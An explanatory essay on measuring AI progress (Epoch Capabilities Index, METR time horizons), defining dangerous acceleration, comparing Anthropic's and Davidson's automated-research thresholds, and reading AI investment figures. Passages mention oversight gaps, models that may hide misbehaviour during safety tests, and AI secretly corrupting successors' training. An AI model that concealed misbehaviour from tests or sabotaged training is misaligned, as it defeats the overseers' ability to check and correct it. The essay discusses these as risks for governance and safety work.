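# How to Tell Whether an AI Capability Race Is Accelerating Dangerously

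## What drives AI progress, and how is its speed measured?

The AI models behind ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks. Developers train them on text, code and other data until they can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The few companies that build the most capable models compete with each other. This competition becomes a capability race when developers or states speed up because they see or expect rivals doing the same. Many people inside and outside the companies ask whether the race now moves faster than anyone can test, secure and oversee the models it produces. Answering them requires knowing what goes into building a model and having a numerical measure of what it can do.

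### What goes into a model

The most visible input is compute, the processing power of the specialised chips on which models learn and run. In a training run, thousands of these chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and developers use the scores to adjust the model further. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies.

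The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. Two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, and final runs made up about 12 and 23 per cent of their R&D compute spending, respectively. The rest went on work such as experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure spending rather than arithmetic operations. The two measures can give different shares because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

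The size of the newest model is a poor measure of the effort behind it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, argues that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The experiments produce better algorithms, meaning network designs and training methods that get more capability out of the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that such software improvements alone double the efficiency of training about every four and a half months. But the effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute and rather small ones at low compute. An improvement that seems to come from a new algorithm may have been worth little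 without the bigger machines that arrived at the same time.

Data is the third input. Developers have relied mostly on internet text and demonstrations by human experts, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers work around this limit by having the model produce its own attempts, checking them with a program, and training the model on those that pass. Biology has no such quick check, because laboratory experiments are slow and expensive and their results are noisy. This is one reason progress is uneven across subjects.

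Research labour also drives AI progress. People choose which experiments to run, write the code, find bugs and interpret the results. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers for this, and AI systems now write most of the code, so compute can be turned into labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That amounts to about 20 million researcher-days of work per day, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. Chan and colleagues do not claim that such systems exist yet.

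Money contributes to AI progress by paying for chips, electricity, salaries and data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### Who is racing

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Their best-known Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year on the same scale, so the gap amounts to a few months. Followers catch up partly by learning from leaders, through publications and rumours or by training on the leaders' output. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for that purpose. Rivalry also affects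 timing. Epoch AI thinks that market pressure probably led OpenAI to release GPT-5 without further training, which would have taken longer. The two countries also compete over chips, since American export controls limit what Chinese organisations can buy. In *Import AI 482*, an issue of his newsletter, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described how a research institute in Shenzhen responded by building a benchmark for using AI to write faster low-level code for Huawei's chips.

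### Many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. Most stop being useful within years or even months because models get nearly every task right. A test hard enough for the newest models cannot measure earlier progress, because all the older models score zero.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the method of Ho and colleagues, gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three quantities that a statistical fit estimates at the same time: the capability C of each model, the difficulty D of each benchmark, and a slope α for each benchmark, which sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

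expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent. The fit estimates capabilities from scores, and it can put them all on one scale because the benchmarks have models in common.

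An index score means nothing on its own, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences between scores do carry meaning, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a steeper rise over time indicates faster progress. A steady rise in the index need not mean a steady rise in other measures. For example, when Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the other measure described below.

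The index inherits the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune models to popular tests and publish only their best results, which Epoch AI partly counters by running its own tests. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The ECI is fitted without release dates or compute figures, so its rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption, but this also means it can't show why scores are rising.

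### Length of task as a yardstick

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, took a different route and measured models against human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A longer one, rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 timed attempts, and the typical time of the successful ones became the length of the task. The researchers then gave each AI system about eight tries per task and fitted a curve:

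chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

A hypothetical system with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 completes one-hour tasks half the time. Fifteen-minute tasks are two halvings shorter, and the formula gives a success rate of 77 per cent for them. For four-hour tasks it gives 23 per cent. For 80 per cent reliability, tasks can be no longer than about 12 minutes. That matches what Kwa and colleagues found for real systems, whose horizons were four to six times shorter at 80 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the system works on them.

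METR's time horizon is appealing because hours mean more to people than index points. But the hours are less reliable than they look. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed a later version with 228 tasks and noted that for 29 per cent of them the human time was an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid timings. They also found that tasks barely get harder for AI systems between about two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both steps are tenfold and look equal on METR's chart. If the underlying ability of successive models grew steadily, progress would seem to speed up between two and thirty minutes and slow down after that.

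The measure also depends on having tasks that the best systems fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and that METR's estimate of 12 hours came with a range from 5 to 66 hours. A horizon measured on software tasks also does not carry over to other work. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at making coffee in a real kitchen.

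In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One of the new tasks was to design tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the AI-made designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same month, the critic Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks AI can handle in real research are far shorter than the benchmark horizons.

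### Symptom and cause

The ECI and the time horizon track AI progress but don't identify its causes. Changing these measurements also doesn't change the capabilities they measure. For example, if every developer stopped publishing test scores, the curves would end, but the models would be as capable as before.

A driver is a factor that would change the rate of AI progress if it alone were altered. A symptom indicator is an observable sign that tends to accompany acceleration but need not cause it. Compute for experiments is a likely driver, because researchers with half as much would probably find fewer improvements. The number of magazine covers about AI is more likely a symptom indicator, since halving it would probably not affect research.

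Investment can be a sign of AI progress, a cause of it, or each in turn. It is a sign when investors spend more because they see better models or strong demand for them. Anthropic, for example, sought more compute because demand for its models was growing fast. Investment is a cause when it funds experiments that would not otherwise have happened. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback loop in its economic model, where higher output finances further research.

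Timing helps to separate what drives progress from what measures it. Developers use the research compute for a model several months before its release, and new data centres and chip factories take years to build. A funding round could therefore hardly have caused a jump in test scores in the same month. It may well affect the following year's models, provided that the money goes into research rather than serving customers. Measures can also affect progress, because investors read them. Nguyen and Fithian presume that METR's chart convinced many people that AI investments would pay off. If so, the chart has helped to fund further progress.

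### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In 2026 concern centred on one driver of AI progress, research done by AI itself. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he had reluctantly come to expect AI research to be automated from end to end. In September, Chan and colleagues, including Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them, compressing years of advances into months or less. They named obstacles that could stop this, including ideas that get harder to find, scarce compute or data, tasks that resist automation and steps that take time. They called the evidence that AI would overcome these obstacles preliminary and mixed, but still urged governments to prepare before such a process begins. By then, calls for a slowdown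 of AI development had already been front-page news in the United States, as Nguyen and Fithian record, with Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among the advocates.

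## When does progress count as accelerating, and when is that dangerous?

The level of AI capability is how much the best models can do at a given date, for example an ECI of 150. The rate of progress is how much a stated measure of capability rises per unit of time, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. If the best ECI score goes from 150 to 165 in one year and to 180 in the next, progress is steady. If it reached 195 in the second year instead, progress would be accelerating.

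Record scores are poor evidence of acceleration, since steady progress also produces a series of records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the stronger claim that the rate at which AI models improve is accelerating. Checking such a claim requires measurements from at least two periods and a choice of units.

### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Suppose METR's time horizon for the best models starts at one hour and doubles every four months. It reaches two hours after four months, four hours after eight months and eight hours after a year. Each gain is larger than the one before, so progress measured in hours is accelerating. On a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height, the same data form a straight line, which shows no acceleration. Both descriptions are correct, but progress accelerates on the logarithmic chart only if the doublings start to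 come faster, say every three months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, points out the same ambiguity in chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the rating system that players use. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength. In the usual version, 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies those odds by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth.

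The ECI works much like Elo. In its formula, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by a constant factor, so the odds grow exponentially when the index rises steadily. With the slope of 0.21 that Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, ten more points multiply the odds by about eight.

The units of such an index are a modelling choice, and a different choice can make an acceleration disappear. Suppose the best model on some index scores 100, and in the following four years the best score reaches 110, 120, 140 and 160. The yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20. If every point above 120 counts as only half a point, the scores become 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, a steady gain of 10 points a year. The models keep the same order, and if the analyst also adjusts the formula that turns capability into expected benchmark scores to match, its predictions stay the same.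 The original units are simpler, because one S-shaped curve works at every level of capability, but the benchmark scores alone can't show that those units are the right ones.

Comparing the dates when AI reaches given capability levels, instead of comparing scores, avoids part of this problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* imagines AI that speeds up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, so that each year brings a decade of human-only progress. That description holds whether capability is measured in points, odds or hours. But it requires knowing when researchers without AI would have reached the new level, which nobody can observe. Analysts have to estimate that date by extending the old trend, and their estimate depends on the scale they use. For example, suppose a time horizon went from one hour to two and then to four in successive years, and then jumped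 to 16 hours the next year. At one doubling a year, that jump would have taken two years, so progress ran at twice its old speed. At the last yearly gain of two hours, it would have taken six years, so progress ran at six times its old speed.

Some measures also rise faster as performance approaches a limit, even if research isn't speeding up. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Halving the failure rate adds 10 hours to this measure for a machine that fails once in 10 hours, but 100 hours for one that fails once in 100. As failures approach zero, the measure approaches infinity, although the machine has only gone from nearly perfect to perfect at one kind of job. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares METR's time horizon to this measure. Even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's set,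 and the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Warnings of an intelligence explosion often involve growth whose percentage rate itself rises, for example 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. Economists' models commonly turn such growth into a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The paper shows that rising percentage growth need not produce such a curve. If improvement comes in separate rounds, the curve can reach infinity only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough, and the time needed for training runs and chip factories makes that unlikely. Whether a curve would reach infinity depends on its whole future course, so no finite set of measurements can settle the question without strong assumptions. Data can help to answer the more modest question of whether the pace has doubled against an agreed baseline.

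### What a definition has to fix

A definition of acceleration needs a baseline period as well as a measure and a scale. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year through 2023, by 15 points a year in 2024 and 2025, and by 24 points in 2026. Progress in 2026 was 2.4 times as fast as in the period through 2023, but only 1.6 times as fast as in 2024 and 2025. A company that had committed to raising an alarm when the rate of progress doubled would have to do so only if it used the earlier baseline.

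The definition also needs a minimum duration, because developers release models at intervals. A developer that releases a model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, is improving at a steady 15 points a year. But a seven-month window can include two releases, and measuring only those months would give a rate of almost 26 points a year.

The pace of progress on coding problems could double with little change in the pace on tasks that have no clear right answer. A claim about AI progress in general therefore needs evidence from a broad set of tasks, or at least a reason to think that the measured tasks represent the rest.

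These choices mattered in the 2026 debate about Anthropic, which produced different estimates of the company's speed-up over the same period. According to Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, the company reported in August that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the test scores showed a factor of only about 1.4. He treated the gain from one unusually large training run as a one-off, while METR counted it as part of the trend. The speed-up also looked smaller when measured against other companies' models than against Anthropic's own past.

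### Danger as a relation between two speeds

Acceleration is dangerous when progress outpaces the ability to test, secure, oversee and govern the systems it produces. Whether a given rate of progress is dangerous therefore depends as much on the speed of that work as on the speed of the models. In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, OpenAI warned in 2023 that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*).

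Anthropic gave a similar warning to potential investors in 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a filing saying that AI-assisted research could advance the company's models faster than it can develop, test and deploy matching safeguards. Late detection would leave less time to prepare those safeguards, and Anthropic added that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away and might miss one again.

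A simple calculation makes the relation concrete:

capability gained during a safeguard cycle = rate of progress × length of the cycle

Suppose building and testing a set of safeguards takes six months. If models gain 15 index points a year, they gain 7.5 points before the safeguards are ready. If they gain 30 points a year, that gap grows to 15 points, and the safeguard team would have to finish in three months to keep it at 7.5.

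If part of the cycle can't be shortened, the team has to speed up the rest by more than progress speeds up. Suppose the team spends two of the six months waiting for outside reviewers and the other four doing its own work. If progress becomes twice as fast, the cycle has to shrink to three months to keep up. That leaves one month for the team's own work, so the team has to work four times as fast. If progress becomes three times as fast, the cycle has to shrink to two months, which leaves no time for the team's own work.

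Anthropic's public safety goals include a cycle of about this length. On 19 February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after about seven and a half months. In that time, models improving at 15 points a year would have gained about nine points, and models improving at 30 points a year almost 19.

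Index points don't all carry the same risk, although the calculation treats them as if they do. One gain of 7.5 points may add nothing dangerous, while another may first enable a model to help someone build a weapon. A constant gap in points therefore doesn't guarantee constant safety. The calculation shows only how much faster safeguards must become to keep the arrangement that existed before the speed-up.

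Like safeguards, oversight has to keep pace with progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Faster research can widen the gap because it produces more code and more decisions to review, and each decision matters more if the next model is a bigger jump. People who no longer write the code themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Even a company with enough capacity for oversight may not use it, because review takes time and money.

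### Does safety work speed up too?

AI can also speed up safety work. If capabilities and safeguards both advance twice as fast, safeguards keep up with the three-month cycle and the gap does not widen.

Anthropic's bug-bounty goal supports this reply. The company built an automated system to look for flaws and finished almost three months early. Taking seven and a half months instead of ten and a half cut the time by a little over a quarter, but doubling the pace of AI progress would require cutting it in half. The planned date was a forecast made with what the company called moderate confidence, so finishing early may partly mean that the task was easier than expected. Anthropic also compared its system with bounties that had run from April to September, and AI can't easily speed up the outside participants in a bounty.

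Automating AI research could also make oversight easier. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI agents leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. If AI takes over routine coding and experiments, researchers will have more time, which they could spend on oversight rather than on making models more capable.

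Safety is harder to measure than capability, which may make safety research harder to automate. A program can check whether a model solved a coding problem, but it is harder to check whether a model is safe, particularly if it may hide its misbehaviour during tests. AI that does research by trying many ideas and keeping those that score best is less useful when the scores are unreliable. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that there is little data on whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. They recommend that companies measure the two separately. Until companies do, there will be little evidence that safety work is keeping pace.

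Some of the work also happens outside the companies. Governments take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and displaced workers need time to retrain. Rapid progress might spur politicians to act, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge, but it might equally push them into making hasty rules. Even if a company's safety team doubles its speed, the company can still release models faster than anyone else can adapt to them.

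When safeguards fall behind, a company can also slow its model development. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. At 15 index points a year, models gain less than two points in six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called the delay substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Rivalry therefore limits how much one company can slow down alone.

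### Two thresholds compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, contains one of the most detailed attempts to define acceleration in a way that guides a company's decisions. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to automated research. The second condition matters because, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it.

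Anthropic calls acceleration dramatic when it observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Anthropic doesn't require proof that AI is the cause, but it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or compute, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

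Anthropic also defines "twice as fast" as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In its example, compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, which gives a ninefold increase in effective compute, the amount of computing that would have produced the same gain with the old algorithms. Two such years multiply effective compute by 9 × 9, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. The example puts progress on a logarithmic scale, although the policy doesn't prescribe a particular index.

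Anthropic's earlier wording, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. According to the company's record of changes (Anthropic, 2026), readers noticed that this could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, the company clarified that it meant capabilities. The difference is large, because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily double the rate of progress if, for instance, they still have to wait for chips.

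Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to respond with ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, regular tests of its models' conduct, and reports that outsiders review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets, not hard commitments. The company recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers would have to make a strong case that even state-backed attackers could not steal and misuse their models, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. The words "or expect" proved important in November 2026, when, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic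 declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought had proposed a stricter arrangement the year before, in a research note that he presented as rough and open to revision. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) covers only software progress (better algorithms, data, prompts and tools), not growth in compute. It sets the danger line at three times the pace of 2020 to 2023. At that speed, a developer that used to halve the compute it needed for a given capability every 12 months would do so every four. It would then need one eighth of the compute after a year, which Davidson compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without any extra training compute. He thinks reaching that pace would take AI that can do more than three quarters of the tasks in AI research.

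Davidson wants the warning to come when progress reaches twice the baseline pace, because a tripling could soon follow. A developer would measure its software progress every two months and sound the warning if it made three years' worth of progress in 18 months or less and AI was plausibly the cause. The long window makes it less likely that a run of good luck triggers the warning. If AI is very probably the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. Since a sudden jump could skip the warning, he adds a separate test of whether AI can carry out many research tasks on its own. A model that fails this test should be very unlikely to triple the pace, even if the test doesn't predict the speed-up accurately.

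Under Davidson's proposal, a developer that sees either warning sign would pause development unless protective measures are already in place. These measures include security that can withstand a well-resourced state, safeguards against AI that secretly corrupts the training of its successors, and an outside body that signs off on major decisions. He also suggests a speed limit, where each company works out how fast it can safely improve its models and commits to going no faster. A company could break its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception is realistic, but it weakens the limit in a capability race, because each company can believe that its rivals are less cautious.

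Both schemes use a doubling, but they would be triggered at different points. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three a year. If software progress alone doubles, the factor for algorithms becomes nine and the year's total is 3 × 9, or 27, which is only one and a half years of baseline progress. If software progress triples, the total is 3 × 27, or 81, which is exactly Anthropic's doubling. On these numbers, Anthropic's threshold falls at Davidson's danger line, where he wants strong protections to be in place already. The match depends on the example's equal shares and on a common baseline, which the two schemes don't have. Still, a developer could pass Davidson's warning well before reaching Anthropic's threshold.

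### Danger without acceleration

Both schemes focus on a change of pace, but a steady pace can be dangerous too. Suppose that models gain 7.5 points in every six-month cycle while safety teams cover only six of them. The shortfall grows by three points a year and reaches 15 points after five years, without any acceleration. Davidson argues that progress in recent years has been very fast and that developers should go more slowly with systems that could pose extreme risks. If he is right, the pace he uses as his baseline may already be too fast for more capable models.

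A one-time speed-up can have the same effect. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, progress would no longer be accelerating, but the dangers of that speed would remain.

Some dangers depend on what a model can do, however slowly it gained the ability. Anthropic has a separate threshold that applies, regardless of the pace of progress, to models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Such a model could do the same harm whether it took one year or ten to develop, although slower progress would leave more time to prepare defences.

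Acceleration can also be harmless, as when chess programs suddenly improve, or when progress doubles in speed but is still slow enough that safeguards will be ready years before they are needed. But acceleration deserves attention even where a steady pace is already risky, because companies and governments plan around the pace they know. A six-month safety test or a two-year legislative process that was fast enough when it was designed may be too slow by the time it is finished.

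## What do surges in hype and investment reveal?

Spending on AI broke records through most of 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from quarterly reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital goods such as data centres and chips in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. In January the four companies expected to spend about $640 billion over the year, and by October they expected to spend $720–740 billion. In November the share prices of AI companies fell steeply. Reading the spending as a sign that AI progress is speeding up, or the fall as a sign that it has stalled, assumes that money follows capability closely.

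### How reliable the figures are

Anthropic's accounts are among the best public evidence of demand for leading AI models, because the company had to publish them in a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). American rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but not the figures for part of a year. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the regulator has not vouched for the document's accuracy.

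Even accounts in a prospectus can mislead. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was only $0.7 billion. An accounting charge made up $72.4 billion of the net loss. The company had raised money through contracts that convert into shares. As investors valued the company more highly, those contracts became more valuable, and it had to record the increase as a loss.

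Companies also quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that companies define it differently, but Anthropic's run rates fit its accounts. Anthropic announced a run rate of $47 billion in May, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, which is about $46 billion over a year. By the end of October the run rate had reached $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026).

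OpenAI's figures are harder to check because it has not gone public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and that the *Financial Times* verified them. In those accounts, revenue was $13.1 billion and the operating loss was $20.9 billion.

Some valuations are based on prices that investors paid, while others are only talk. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. They valued it at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November 2026. In the weeks before that sale, figures of $2 trillion and $1.1 trillion circulated. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* attributes the lower figure only to "some on Wall Street".

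Adoption by firms has grown quickly too. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. These counts, from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), are better evidence than surveys that ask firms whether they use AI, because a firm can answer yes after a small trial. But Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) noted in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that five customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time.

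### What each kind of money tracks

Revenue mostly tracks what today's models are worth to customers. The writer Benjamin Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In spring 2026, his *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google. Their combined revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026.

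That looks like acceleration, but it can happen without any company growing faster than before. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, 222.5 and then about 1,429. The combined growth rate rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold only because the faster company makes up more of the total. Todd thought something similar was happening as Anthropic, growing about tenfold a year, caught up with OpenAI, which was growing three- to fourfold. He suggested watching whether Anthropic would keep its pace afterwards.

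Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by 132 per cent in the first quarter, 144 per cent in the second and 47 per cent in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). Growth of 47 per cent a quarter multiplies revenue by between four and five in a year, close to OpenAI's earlier pace. The October run rate implies about the same growth. Todd had expected a slowdown because there was too little compute to serve so many new customers, so the slower growth doesn't show that Anthropic's models improved more slowly.

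Valuations track expected profit but can rise even when expectations become more modest. In September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at up to 37 times its annualized revenue of just over $5 billion. By mid-2026 the multiple was about 22, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, and at the November sale it was about 19. The valuation had risen eightfold in 14 months, but investors were paying about half as much for each dollar of revenue.

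A high ratio of valuation to revenue is also weak evidence of a bubble when revenue grows this fast. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, written in early 2025, noted that investors valued OpenAI at about 46 times its revenue, compared with 12 times for software companies in general. OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024 and took in $13.1 billion in 2025. The same valuation would have been 13 times the 2025 figure. The optimists were right about demand, but OpenAI made an operating loss that year, so it was still unclear whether it could become profitable.

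Some investment doesn't reflect a judgment about AI. Index funds buy every company in an index, and one analytics firm estimated that they would buy about $19 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Fear of missing out also adds to demand. Investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were for sale, but buyers often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. Technology companies, too, spend partly because their rivals do.

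The same money can also be counted in several indicators. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13 per cent, and both sell it computing power. A dollar that Google invests in Anthropic can return as revenue for Google's cloud business and then help justify building another data centre. Critics call this circular financing, and it makes demand look more widespread than it is.

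The price of renting chips may be a more direct sign. Todd argues that as AI gets better at paid work, competition among buyers should push the price of compute up towards the value of that work. Rental prices had fallen by about 30 per cent a year as chips improved, but rose by 30 per cent in the four months before he wrote. Prices can also rise because suppliers deliver late or run short of parts, so a price rise is a stronger sign when the supply of chips is growing fast.

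### From money to chips to models

Capital spending is a better measure of future compute than of today's models, because data centres take time to build and models then take time to train. If a data centre ordered in November 2026 took two years to build and another eight months to produce a model, that model would appear in the summer of 2029. Servers can be put to use sooner if the building is already finished. Together, servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter.

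Many of the largest sums are commitments for later years. By the end of September, Google had promised $924 billion in future purchases, and Meta will start leasing data centres in Texas and Louisiana in 2028 and 2029. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895 billion, almost all for computing. Some of this money may never be spent on AI, since Anthropic can cancel one contract with SpaceX from 2027 at 90 days' notice. Microsoft also cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

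A company may not yet have spent the money it has raised. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In the first half of 2026, its revenue covered nearly all its operating costs, including $8.9 billion for computing. Its record share sale in November is therefore weak evidence of how it built the models it was already selling, but the money could pay for much larger experiments later.

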